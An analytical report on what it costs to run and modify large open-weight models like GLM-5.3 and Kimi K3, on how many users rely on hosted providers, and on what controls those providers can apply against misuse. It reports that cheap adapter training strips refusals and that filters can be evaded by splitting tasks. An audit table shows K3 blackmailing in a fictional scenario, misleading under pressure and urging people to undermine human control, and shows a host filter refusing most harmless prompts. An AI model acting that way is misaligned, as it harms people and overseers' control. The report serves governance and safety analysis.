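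Other hosts can charge less than this when customers can wait for results. Doubleword charges the same as Z.ai for immediate answers from GLM-5.3 but half as much for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. It also halves the price of K3 for overnight jobs, to $1.50 and $7.50.

At launch, hosted GLM-5.3 produced about 90 tokens a second. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives 62 tokens a second for K3. Customers who don't want to write code can buy a subscription, which takes no more skill to use than any other website. Z.ai's coding plans cost $18 to $168 a month, and Kimi's paid memberships cost $19 to $199 when billed monthly.

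The price gap between hosted access and GPU rental has widened. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell over the year while H200 rents rose.

### Why a private copy costs so much more per token

Providers rent or buy the same GPUs as everyone else. They can sell tokens cheaply because they serve many customers at once, and each reading of the weights from memory then produces a token for every one of them. The cost per token follows from the rent and the total output:

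> cost per million output tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

One person using GLM-5.3 at 86 tokens a second on a node that rents for $34 an hour pays about $111 per million output tokens, 25 times Z.ai's price. The cost per token rises further if they pause to read the answers, because they are still paying rent.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured this effect on smaller models. Running Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25. Across six configurations (three models at two levels of precision), light use cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much per token as full use. Patil points out that most public cost calculators leave this out, so they greatly underestimate the cost of self-hosting at low traffic. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists utilization first among the factors that determine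 the cost of running an open-weight model.

### Three workloads

The cheapest route depends on the amount of work. The comparison below uses three workloads:

- **A few questions.** Ten questions of 1,000 tokens each, with answers of 5,000 tokens including the model's reasoning.
- **A week of agent work.** One hundred coding tasks, each with 75,000 output tokens, the amount GLM-5.3 used on Z.ai's coding benchmark. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so each task is assumed to have 1.5 million input tokens, 90 per cent of them cached.
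- **A year-round service.** Five hundred such tasks every day, spread evenly.

Under these assumptions, a task costs $0.89 on GLM-5.3 and $1.98 on K3 through the developers' own services. Input makes up almost two thirds of the GLM-5.3 cost. The K3 figure is probably too high, because K3 seems to need fewer tokens than GLM-5.3. On Artificial Analysis's mixture of tasks, K3 cost $0.84 per task and GLM-5.3 cost $0.68, even though K3's output price is more than three times GLM-5.3's.

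In the table, renters pay for one hour to ask a few questions and for 24 hours to do the agent work, because 7.5 million tokens take about a day at 86 tokens a second. The rental ranges for GLM-5.3 run from the September price of eight H200s to their late-November price. The ranges for K3 run from the September price of sixteen H200s to the late-November price of eight B300s. Buyers' costs include the hardware, spread over four years, and electricity, but not staff or premises.

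| Route | A few questions | A week of agent work | A year-round service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, hosted provider | $0.23 | $89 | $163,000 |
| GLM-5.3, rented by the hour | $34–55 | $820–1,320 | $301,000–482,000 |
| GLM-5.3, bought node | $370,000 up front | $370,000 up front | $103,000 |
| Kimi K3, hosted provider | $0.78 | $198 | $361,000 |
| Kimi K3, rented by the hour | $69–87 | $1,650–2,080 | $601,000–760,000 |
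| Kimi K3, two bought nodes | $740,000 up front | $740,000 up front | $205,000 |

For a few questions, using the provider is over a hundred times cheaper than renting a node for GLM-5.3. The difference is only $34 to $55, though, so it matters little to somebody who wants to keep their questions private. A person who already owns a computer like the Optane machine could get the same answers in under five hours for the price of the electricity.

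A week of agent work costs roughly ten times as much on a rented node as from a provider. A renter could narrow the gap by running several tasks at once, since the node can serve five agents nearly as easily as one. Finishing the work in about five hours would cut the bill for GLM-5.3 to between $170 and $280. Slow memory is no longer much use for this amount of work. At 3 tokens a second, the Optane machine would finish about 24 of the hundred tasks in the week, and fewer after counting the time it needs to read the input.

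Buying is the cheapest of the three options for the year-round service. With this mix of input and output, a bought H200 node running GLM-5.3 costs less than the provider once it averages about 270 output tokens a second, which is what about three agents produce working day and night. A node rented by the hour at the September price has to average about 800 to cost less than the provider. That should be achievable, because Patil's two H100s produced about 4,500 tokens a second at full load with a model that has a third as many active parameters. A busier service than the one in the table could therefore rent by the hour for less than the provider charges.

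Long-term contracts also lower the rent. Patil estimates that reserved capacity, and capacity that the owner can take back at short notice, costs 0.3 to 0.7 times the ordinary price. Featherless advertises a dedicated deployment of GLM-5.2 on four of AMD's MI325X GPUs for $7,592 a month, or about $91,000 a year. That is less than the annual cost of the purchased node, and the customer needs no server room.

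A real service can save far more by self-hosting than the table suggests if the alternative is a closed model. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which describes a large conversational assistant, estimates serving costs of about $200,000 a year on the operator's own hardware, against $6 million at a proprietary provider's list price. The estimate leaves out engineers' wages. More importantly, the $6 million includes any premium charged for the closed model, so the thirtyfold saving is a poor guide to how the cost of self-hosting GLM-5.3 compares with buying it from a host.

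The hardware barrier therefore prices out private use that is fast and sustained. Running one private copy of K3 for a year costs at least $600,000 on servers rented by the hour, and buying the servers costs $740,000 up front. Nearly all individuals would be unable to afford a private campaign with dozens of agents running for months. An evening of private questions costs only about as much as a dinner for two, and a week of private agent work about as much as a good laptop, so the barrier doesn't price out either.

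### What it costs to modify a model

Adapter training for either model fits on a single node, so the hourly prices above also apply to modification. GLM-5.3 costs $34 to $55 an hour on eight H200s, and K3 costs $87 an hour on eight B300s. Ten hours of training would cost $340 to $550 for GLM-5.3 and $870 for K3.

An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, found that under $500 of computing and about ten hours were enough to remove most of the model's refusals. K3 is nearly three times as large, so the same change might cost more, but even five times as much would be under $2,500.

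Modifying a model costs more than the computing bill. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) breaks down the cost of an ordinary commercial job, teaching a model with 8 billion parameters to follow a company's procedures. Generating the training examples cost about $40, and the training itself cost $10 to $40. Failed attempts and an expert's time would add to this, and for a very large model they could easily cost more than renting the hardware.

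Some misusers may not need to pay to modify a model, because the released version doesn't refuse their requests. Forkast describes an assessment in which K3, as released, helped with exploit development "without pushback".

Full fine-tuning is expensive enough to be a real obstacle. K3 needs about twenty B300 nodes, which cost $1,740 an hour, or about $290,000 for a week of training. GLM-5.3 needs eleven H200 nodes, which cost $63,000 to $102,000 for a week. But adapter training is enough to weaken a model's refusals, so nobody has to pay these sums to do that.

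### Who pays for an altered copy

One person can alter a model and share it with everyone else, so the cost of altering it arises only once:

> cost per user = cost of the alteration ÷ number of users + that user's running cost

If someone spends $870 altering K3 and a thousand people use the result, the alteration costs 87 cents per user. The people who download it pay none of that, and they don't need the training data or the skill to fine-tune a model. An assessor should therefore ask whether the person who would alter and share K3 could afford to fine-tune it, rather than whether a typical misuser could.

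Hardware still matters for running the altered copy. Providers that sell the official GLM-5.3 for $4.40 per million tokens offer the version with its refusals intact, so someone who wants the altered version has to run it privately. In the table, that means paying $34 to $55 for an hour's rental instead of 23 cents for ten questions. The extra money and effort may put off many casual users.

They can share that cost, however. A node that runs GLM-5.3 continuously costs about $25,000 a month at the September price. If one person rents it, loads the altered copy and sells access to 500 customers, $50 a month from each covers the rent. The operator becomes a small hosted provider without the usual rules, and the customers need neither hardware nor skill. Such a business is vulnerable because it depends on one operator, who must find customers without attracting attention and keep a rental account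 for months.

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training examples and chooses a few settings, and the company trains an adapter on its own GPUs, usually charging by the number of tokens in the training data. Customers share the hardware, as they do with hosted inference, so a customer with a small job doesn't have to pay for a whole node. If the company also runs the modified model and charges per token, a customer can modify and use a model of K3's size without renting a GPU.

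This again lets a company see what customers are doing, because it receives the training examples and can test the finished model before handing it over. How much that helps depends on whether the company checks the examples and the model, and whether customers can download the adapter. An adapter with 7.5 billion parameters, the size that results from adapting every expert in GLM-5.3, takes up only 15 GB at 16 bits. Once a customer has downloaded it, they can pass it to anyone who has the original weights, and the company can no longer withdraw it.

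## Measuring how many users rely on hosted providers

Nobody has counted how many users of large open-weight models rely on hosts and how many run their own copies. Hosts know their own customers, but there is little data on people who run private copies. Partial figures suggest that hosts serve more than four fifths of the users of a model that takes up a whole server node, such as GLM-5.3, and an even larger share of K3's users. For models that fit on a gaming graphics card, hosts may serve only a minority.

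Here, a user is whoever decides where the model runs, whether a person or an organisation. A company whose whole staff shares a private copy counts as one user.

### What routing services and hosts can count

Routing services pass each request to the model and host the customer has chosen, so they can compare use across many companies. On one such service, Vercel's AI Gateway, open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of tokens in June 2026, up from 11 per cent in April, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share reached 62 per cent on 22 August.

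These figures don't measure what share of users rely on hosted providers, because every token on a gateway goes to a host, and someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented node never appears in the data. The rise shows that open-weight models are gaining on closed ones among customers who already buy hosted access. Self-hosting could have doubled or halved over the same period without changing the figures.

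Vercel's figure also understates the open-weight share of volume, because it includes only tokens that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve from their own models on the gateway. If another company hosts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, those tokens don't count as open-weight.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly from the year to November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models accounted for about a third of the total. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) describes this figure as a share of tokens routed on OpenRouter, which is more accurate than Mozilla's statement that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage".

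OpenRouter's data are more useful for showing which sizes of model people use through hosts. DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens, and Qwen's came second with 5.59 trillion. Early in the period, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which each have 671 billion parameters, made up over half of all open-weight tokens. Some of the most popular open models on OpenRouter were therefore too large for almost anyone to run at home.

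Over the same year, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that this may only reflect the limits of OpenRouter's data, because people often run small models themselves. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai article, makes the same objection. The study's "large" category mixes node-sized models with smaller ones, because it starts at 70 billion parameters, which take 35 GB at 4 bits and fit on one data-centre GPU.

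Hosts' own totals are much bigger than OpenRouter's. Constellation Research cites Together AI's claim of more than 400 trillion tokens a month and Fireworks' claim of more than 40 trillion a day. At that rate, Fireworks handles as many tokens in two and a half days as the whole OpenRouter study covered. Neither figure comes with a customer count. Together AI also says it grew to that level from 30 billion tokens a month in nine months. This 13,000-fold rise is so steep that the starting figure may be wrong or measure something narrower.

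Together, the two hosts process about 53 trillion tokens a day. One person running a GLM-5.3 agent day and night at 86 output tokens a second would use about 156 million, assuming 20 input tokens for each output token, as in the agent workload priced earlier. Ten thousand such people would use 1.6 trillion tokens a day, equal to 3 per cent of the two hosts' total, and would need nodes costing about $3.7 billion. Individuals with private copies therefore can't account for much of the token total.

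Companies could account for much more. The payments company Stripe, for example, runs open models itself with vLLM and handles 50 million calls a day (Carey, 2026, in *Mozilla Report*). At OpenRouter's average of about 5,400 tokens per request, that would be 270 billion tokens a day, though Stripe's calls may be much shorter. About two hundred companies with that volume would match Together AI and Fireworks combined. The hosts' share of tokens is therefore harder to estimate than their share of users.

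### What developers report

Surveys can include people whose usage does not pass through routers. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Of those who used open models, 51 per cent had one in a live product.

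The published results don't separate hosted from self-hosted use. A developer who sends requests to Z.ai's servers and one who runs an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop both count as users of open models. Together, the two percentages mean that about 40 per cent of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production, compared with one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers in June. Some of the gap may be self-hosting, which the gateway doesn't record, but some must come from the use of other hosts and from comparing a survey of developers with a count of corporate customers.

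The developers' complaints suggest that self-hosting may be more common than the routing data indicates. Common complaints were about the complexity of deployment and scaling, maintenance, and managing infrastructure and its costs, while few were about the models' performance. A host does most of that work for its customers, so many of these developers must have run a model themselves or tried to.

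SlashData also found that large companies were hardly more likely than small ones to get open models into production. The rate for open models stayed between 53 and 57 per cent across company sizes, while the rate for closed models rose with company size from 54 to 73 per cent. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise isn't the obstacle to using open models. If so, many organisations that could afford a node may still prefer a hosted provider. But large companies could also have legal or security reasons for avoiding open models, and SlashData doesn't report how big the models were.

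### Why downloads are not users

On 2 September 2026, eight days after Z.ai released the weights, GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads on Hugging Face, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Compressed copies from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, had another 74,544. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348.

Even Flash is too big for a gaming card, because its 321 billion parameters take about 161 GB at 4 bits. Some people who downloaded it may have run it on several GPUs, or slowly from ordinary memory, but it seems unlikely that hundreds of thousands did so in the first eight days.

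Download counts can overstate how many people run a model, partly because software fetches models automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads, gives the example of OPT-125M, a small old model that vLLM's automated tests download repeatedly. The study uses internal records that count each user at most once a day per model, but a person who fetches the same model on ten days still counts ten times. Some people also download a model and then find that they can't run it.

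The download count can also be too low. A host may download GLM-5.3 once and serve it to thousands of customers, or a company may download it once and copy the files to all its servers. Copies shared outside Hugging Face aren't counted. Downloads by hosts and by self-hosters also look alike, so nobody can work out the split between them from the total.

The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but a few very large models pull that figure up. The median model had only 406 million and would run on almost any laptop. Developers were creating much larger models than people were downloading, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* infers that most people who deploy models lack the hardware for the newest ones.

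Hugging Face (2026) cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size group, in which the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion. The number of people with the hardware to run each size must differ by far more than that. The most likely explanation is that hosts, companies and automated systems account for a large share of big-model downloads.

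### What people run on their own machines

GPU rental companies are well placed to measure self-hosting, but they publish little about it. Daniels (2026), in *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative*, summarises data from the rental company Runpod, which has more than 500,000 developers and companies as customers. Its customers deployed Alibaba's Qwen more than any other language model family, and almost none used Meta's Llama 4. Qwen models range from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions, so the ranking doesn't show how many customers rented a whole node. Runpod could evidently find out, because it classified the models its customers ran and matched workloads to GPUs.

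The best evidence on the sizes of the models people run on their own hardware comes from machines whose owners left them open to the internet, often by accident. Many of these machines run Ollama, a free program for running models locally. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. Anyone who finds such a machine can list its models and usually use them.

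SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the largest published scan, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries. Most machines appeared intermittently, and 36 per cent appeared only once. A steady core of about 23,000, or 13 per cent, produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. Within this population, about 5,000 machines combined advanced functions with high availability, averaging 87 per cent uptime.

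Most of these machines held small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26 per cent of machines, and sizes of 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion were nearly as common. Of the compression formats that SentinelLABS saw, 72 per cent used 4 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model takes 7 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all of which include small models.

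Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a finer breakdown from one day in September 2025. The table groups Censys' size bands by the hardware each would need.

| Size of running model | Share of running models | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 GB | 87.4% | A gaming card or a good laptop |
| 10 to 50 GB | 11.4% | One or two large consumer cards, or one data-centre GPU |
| 50 to 200 GB | 0.9% | A workstation or part of a node |
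| 200 to 500 GB | 0.16% | About half a node, enough for GLM-5.3 at 4 bits |
| Over 500 GB | 0.07% | A whole node or more |

Only about one in 430 running models was larger than 200 GB. Less than a year earlier, models of that size had accounted for over half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. One source counts running models and the other counts tokens, but a contrast this large is hard to explain unless most users of the biggest models rely on hosted providers.

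Going by model names would have given a very different impression. When Censys prompted the exposed models about their instructions, the most common reply, at 9 per cent, identified the model as DeepSeek-R1. The full R1 takes over 300 GB even at 4 bits, so nearly all of these must have been the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output and released under a similar name.

Nobody knows how many exposed machines there are. Censys found 21,100 but counted only 10,600, because many of the rest looked like honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to study attackers). LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported about 12,000 in February 2026. The security firm Cyera put the number above 300,000 in May, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

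Much of the apparent growth comes from differences in method. insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found over 25,000 machines in April 2026, about 22 times the 1,139 that the security team Cisco Talos had found in September 2025. insecurestack thinks better indexing explains part of the difference and real growth explains the rest. But Censys found over nine times as many machines as Talos in September 2025, even after removing suspected decoys. insecurestack's count is only a little more than double the Censys figure.

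Many of the machines are also idle. insecurestack sampled 254 of them in the European Union and found that only 8 to 12 per cent had a model loaded in memory at any time. The most popular model there was a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The scans give conflicting evidence on whether the owners are hobbyists. LeakIX says the machines it found aren't home set-ups, but the four cloud networks it names hold only about a third of them. SentinelLABS found 56 per cent of its machines on telecom networks that include home internet providers. When it grouped the networks differently, large clouds had 32 per cent and telecom or residential networks had another 32 per cent. It couldn't classify 16 to 19 per cent.

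### A range for each size of model

These sources allow a rough estimate of the hosts' share of users:

> hosted share = hosted users ÷ (hosted users + self-hosting users)

The estimate of self-hosting users starts with a low figure of 10,600 machines, from the one-day scan, and a high figure of 175,108, from the long scan. It counts each machine as one user running one model and splits each total among the model sizes in the Censys table. It then multiplies by 100, assuming that one in a hundred self-hosted machines is open to the internet. That ratio is a guess, though Ollama is closed to the internet by default, which suggests that exposed machines are a small minority.

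The low estimate of hosted users is 200,000 for each size of model. It is based on OpenRouter, which serves "millions of developers and end-users" according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and on the assumptions that this means at least 2 million people and that a tenth of them use open models of a given size. The high estimate, 2 million, allows for other hosts and for the developers' own websites and apps. Adding up every host's customers would overcount, because many customers use several hosts.

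| Hardware needed | Self-hosting users | Hosted share, calculated | Likely hosted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer GPU | 0.9 to 15 million | 1 to 68% | 10 to 50% |
| One node | 2,400 to 40,000 | 83 to 99.9% | 95 to 99% |
| Several nodes | fewer than 740 to 12,000 | 94% to nearly 100% | over 98% |

The last column is a judgement about where in each range the true share lies. For one node, the low end of 83 per cent rests on assumptions that all raise the self-hosted share. Each address seen in 293 days is counted as a separate user, although a home connection's address can change, and OpenRouter is the only host included. The true share is therefore probably much closer to the top of the range.

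For models that need several nodes, the scans can give only an upper bound. Ollama runs a model on a single machine, so the scans wouldn't detect a copy of K3 spread over two H200 nodes. The estimate therefore uses all running models above 500 GB, most of which would fit on one node. K3 belongs between the two rows because the number of nodes it needs depends on the chips.

The guess about exposure affects the estimate most. If only one self-hosted machine in a thousand were exposed, 400,000 people could be running node-sized models, and the hosted share could be as low as 33 per cent. People who run large models also often prefer vLLM to Ollama, so the scans would miss more of them.

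Download counts provide a check that doesn't depend on exposure or software. GLM-5.3 and Unsloth's copies of it were downloaded about 169,000 times together in the first eight days. If each download came from a different person who then ran the model privately, 200,000 hosted users would still be 54 per cent of all users. If one download in ten led to a private copy, hosted users would be 92 per cent. Both downloads and the number of hosted users will have grown since then.

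The range in the consumer-GPU row is so wide that it supports only a weak conclusion: a large share of users self-host models of that size, so rules for hosting providers would miss them.

### Tokens, users and misusers

Measuring reliance on hosts by share of tokens gives the most weight to the heaviest users. The year-round service priced earlier runs 500 agent tasks a day and uses about 790 million tokens, as many as 13,000 people who each ask ten questions. If the service moved from a host to its own node and those people stayed, hosts would lose half of the combined tokens but only one user.

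In Vercel's June figures, open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of tokens but under 4 per cent of spending, and one in eight enterprise customers used them in production. After GLM-5.2 came out that month, its customer count grew much faster than its token volume.

The share of misusers who go through hosts can differ even more from the share of all users, because misusers have reasons of their own for choosing where to run a model. The two shares are linked by how common misuse is in each group:

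> self-hosting misusers ÷ hosted misusers = *k* × (self-hosting users ÷ hosted users)

Here *k* is the rate of misuse among self-hosters divided by the rate among hosted users. The next table shows how the share of misusers who use hosts changes with *k*, assuming that hosts serve 98 per cent of a model's users.

| Misuse among self-hosters, compared with hosted users (*k*) | Misusers who go through a host |
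|---|---|
| Equally common | 98% |
| 10 times as common | 83% |
| 50 times as common | 49% |
| 100 times as common | 33% |

Nobody has measured *k*, but it could easily be large in small groups. If one in 10,000 hosted users and one in 100 self-hosters meant to do serious harm, *k* would be 100, even though 99 per cent of self-hosters had no such intent.

The scan data offer only weak evidence of misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards. The true number may be higher because the scan could read only instructions that the machines made visible. The figure doesn't show how many owners misuse their models, since many people remove safeguards to write fiction or because refusals annoy them. A count of owners would also miss criminals who use other people's exposed machines.

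Other evidence suggests that people who want fewer restrictions don't always self-host. Over half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter went to roleplay, a category that includes adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues think looser content filters partly explain this. If a hosted model does what someone wants, they have little reason to rent a node.

The ratio also depends on how hosts treat misusers. A misuser banned by one host may give up, move to a laxer host or start self-hosting, and self-hosting raises *k*. A measurement made while hosts rarely refuse anyone would therefore overstate how many misusers hosts would still serve, and could still stop, after tightening their rules.

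## Checking what hosted providers can change after release, and what they do

Hosted providers can stop misuse only if they notice it, and how much they notice depends partly on their own choices. A company that serves GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can change its service at any time. It can ask customers for identification, refuse some kinds of payment, filter requests, keep logs, cap usage, restrict fine-tuning or stop offering the model.

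What the company sells determines which of these measures work. With per-token access, many customers share a copy of the model and the provider's software handles every request. With a dedicated deployment, the provider runs a separate copy for one customer on reserved GPUs. A GPU rental company supplies only the server.

### What a provider must see for each control to work

| Control | What the provider must see | Per-token access | Dedicated deployment | GPU rental |
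|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account rules | Enough activity to notice a breach | Works | Works in part | Depends on outside complaints |
| Identity checks | Identity documents or company records | Works | Works | Works |
| Payment rules | Billing details | Works | Works | Works |
| Filters | The text of requests and answers as it passes | Works | Works if the provider builds one in | Doesn't work |
| Logging | The same text, stored for later | Works | Works if the provider stores traffic | Records only the account and its GPU use |
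| Rate limits | Token counts | Works | Limits only the size of the deployment | Limits only the number of GPUs |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Training examples or the finished model | Works if the provider runs the training | Works if the provider runs the training | Doesn't work |
| Withdrawing a model | Which model is running | Works | Works if the provider supplied the model | Requires closing the account |

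Identity checks and payment rules don't require access to any text, so both hosts and GPU rental companies can use them. But they identify only the account holder, which may be a software company passing on requests from thousands of its own users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI at the point of use, contrasts hosting models with training them. A cloud company that rents out a training cluster deals with a large, identifiable customer and a long job, while a host receives a large number of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

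A filter is usually a classifier, a small model that scores each request or answer for signs of harm. It can score text in real time without storing it. But someone may get past it by splitting a forbidden task into many questions that are each harmless on their own. If the provider keeps logs, it can review the whole series and search for other accounts that sent similar questions.

Rate limits restrict customers by volume, regardless of intent. The ten-question workload priced earlier uses 60,000 tokens, while a single agent task uses about 1.6 million. A cap of a million tokens a day on unverified accounts would allow all ten questions but stop the agent partway through its first task. It would therefore hinder automated hacking, which takes many long attempts, more than it would hinder someone with a few questions about a pathogen. Customers can also spread the work over many accounts,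 so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks who opens them.

In a dedicated deployment, the provider still operates the server and can put a filter in the serving software. Amazon does this for its own Nova Forge models, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Providers of open models may choose to see less of what customers send. Hugging Face, for example, does not store the text sent to its dedicated Inference Endpoints.

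Fine-tuning services differ in how much they reveal to the provider. Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* describes three arrangements:

- The customer uploads the training examples to Fireworks' storage.
- The examples stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and Fireworks reads them there during training.
- The customer converts the examples to tokens and sends them in batches, which Fireworks processes without keeping a dataset.

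Fireworks could inspect the examples in all three cases, because tokens are not encrypted and anyone with an open model's files can turn them back into text. It also keeps checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model in training, for 30 days unless the customer asks for earlier deletion. It could test these to see whether the model had stopped refusing dangerous requests. Fireworks says it keeps them so that jobs can be restarted, and doesn't mention checking for misuse.

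A host that sells a model per token can easily withdraw it. A GPU rental company can remove a ready-made template, such as Vast.ai's for K3, but customers can still download the weights and set up the model themselves. The company would have to close a customer's account to prevent this, and it can rarely see evidence that would justify closing it.

### What seven providers promise in writing

Opening an account usually takes little more than an email address and a way to pay. Together AI asks for contact and billing details. OpenRouter asks for the same under its *Terms of Service* (2026), which also allow payment in cryptocurrency. It accepts up to $25,000 per purchase, enough for about 12,600 of the K3 agent tasks priced earlier, at Moonshot's prices and ignoring OpenRouter's fees. OpenRouter can demand further information to confirm that a customer is following a model's terms, but it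 doesn't routinely require an identity document. Hugging Face requires a token from a registered account, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*.

Many hosts promise to keep little or no text. In *Zero data retention*, Fireworks AI promises to hold prompts and answers for open models only in temporary memory unless the customer opts in to storage. But one of its interfaces stores conversations for up to 30 days by default, and batch jobs need stored datasets. Hugging Face makes a similar promise in *Security & Compliance* for requests it passes to other hosts, whose own policies then apply. CheapestInference is a small host that advertises privacy, but its *Privacy & Data Handling* allows staff to inspect a small portion of requests for debugging or security.

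Because of these promises, a host that learns of an attack in November may have no record of who asked for help with it in October. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, also says it never sends customers' data to the model's original developer. Moonshot can therefore watch for misuse of K3 on its own service, but not on copies that other companies run.

Amazon Bedrock, the model service of the largest cloud company, AWS, checks more than the other providers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that label text by type of harm and level of confidence. AWS may run them on other developers' models and on models that customers have fine-tuned. No person reads the text.

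The table gives written policy only. A dash means no entry, not that the provider has no rule.

| Provider | Date of policy | Banned uses | Identity and payment | Text kept | Stated enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 19 May 2026 | Crime, pornography, libel, material harmful to minors | Email and billing details | Customer can turn storage off | May monitor use; may suspend for a breach or a credible risk of harm |
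| Fireworks AI | Terms: 5 May 2026. Data policy: undated | Illegal or fraudulent use; promoting hatred or violence; anything it finds objectionable | — | None by default for open models, with exceptions | May close accounts without giving a cause |
| OpenRouter | 31 August 2026 | Illegal use; breaking a model's own terms; unapproved red-teaming | Contact details; card or cryptocurrency | None unless the customer opts in, except temporarily for some jobs | May screen for malware and known child abuse material; may suspend anyone |
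| Hugging Face (Inference Providers) | Undated | — | Registered account | No requests or answers | — |
| AWS (Amazon Bedrock) | Undated; retention rule from August 2026 | AWS's own list and the model developer's | — | Up to 30 days for certain models | Automated classifiers |
| DigitalOcean | Undated | — | — | No agent inputs or outputs when using third-party providers | — |
| CheapestInference | Undated | — | Card or cryptocurrency | Normally only counts, times and costs | May inspect a small portion |

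The Fireworks ban comes from ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, an archived extract from Fireworks' terms. Its last category covers anything Fireworks considers harmful, "in our sole discretion". A second extract on ConductAtlas gives Fireworks the right to suspend an account with or without notice. Providers therefore have the contractual power to remove users who misuse a model, but they mostly haven't promised to look for them.

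OpenRouter bans red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) without its approval, which can affect people who test hosts' safeguards. Researchers must apply in writing, and OpenRouter often decides within five business days. It warns that its own monitoring and the model providers' monitoring will flag unapproved attempts.

OpenRouter also uses a hosted model to sort customers' inputs into categories for its public rankings, without storing the inputs or linking them to accounts. If it changed its terms, it could use similar software to flag accounts that repeatedly ask for help with attacks. That would give customers less privacy, and a classifier built to recognise roleplay or programming wouldn't necessarily recognise an attack.

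Providers revise their rules after a model comes out. K3's weights appeared on 27 July 2026, and ConductAtlas recorded changes to OpenRouter's terms on 5 August and 1 September. The September changes included a minimum age of 18 and the right to scan uploaded files for malware and child abuse material. No evidence links either set of changes to K3. OpenRouter gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially affect customers' rights, while other changes take effect when posted.

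Amazon changed Bedrock's terms on abuse detection and data retention on 2 June 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*. By August, it was storing inputs and outputs of certain models for up to 30 days so that automated systems could search them for abuse. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. The affected models may not include any open-weight ones, but the change shows that a provider can stop offering zero retention when it thinks a model is dangerous enough.

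### What providers have been seen to do

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, Anzen Research, 10 August 2026) contains the most direct comparison of two hosts. Agarwal ran the same tests on K3 through Moonshot's service, which had a filter, and on the official weights through Together AI, which had none. Reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together AI. The tests used single questions, without tools, at the providers' default settings.

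| Test | Moonshot: filter, reasoning on | Together AI: no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused or left unanswered | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused or left unanswered | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a fictional office scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty when under pressure to mislead (out of 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade someone to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

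The differences in the last three rows can't be attributed to the filter, because reasoning could explain some or all of them. A model that reasons before answering may be more likely to notice that blackmail is wrong or that it is being tested, and K3 often said that it was being tested. Agarwal therefore presents the Moonshot figures as a lower bound on bad behaviour and warns that the Together AI figures aren't an upper bound.

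The first two rows are better evidence of filtering. Most of the harmless prompts sent to Moonshot got no answer, as did 93.1 per cent of the questions in WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be useful for weapons. A model that declines a request usually writes a sentence or two, so an empty reply suggests a cause outside the model. This isn't conclusive, because a reasoning model can also return nothing if it uses up its token allowance before it reaches the answer, and the audit doesn't report a check for that.

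If the filter does explain the empty replies, it separates unsafe requests from harmless ones poorly. On these prompts, the share of unsafe requests that got no help rose by 11.5 percentage points, and the share of harmless requests that got none rose by 66. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, so ordinary customers would have far fewer requests blocked. Still, a host competing for customers has a commercial reason not to install such a filter when its rivals have none.

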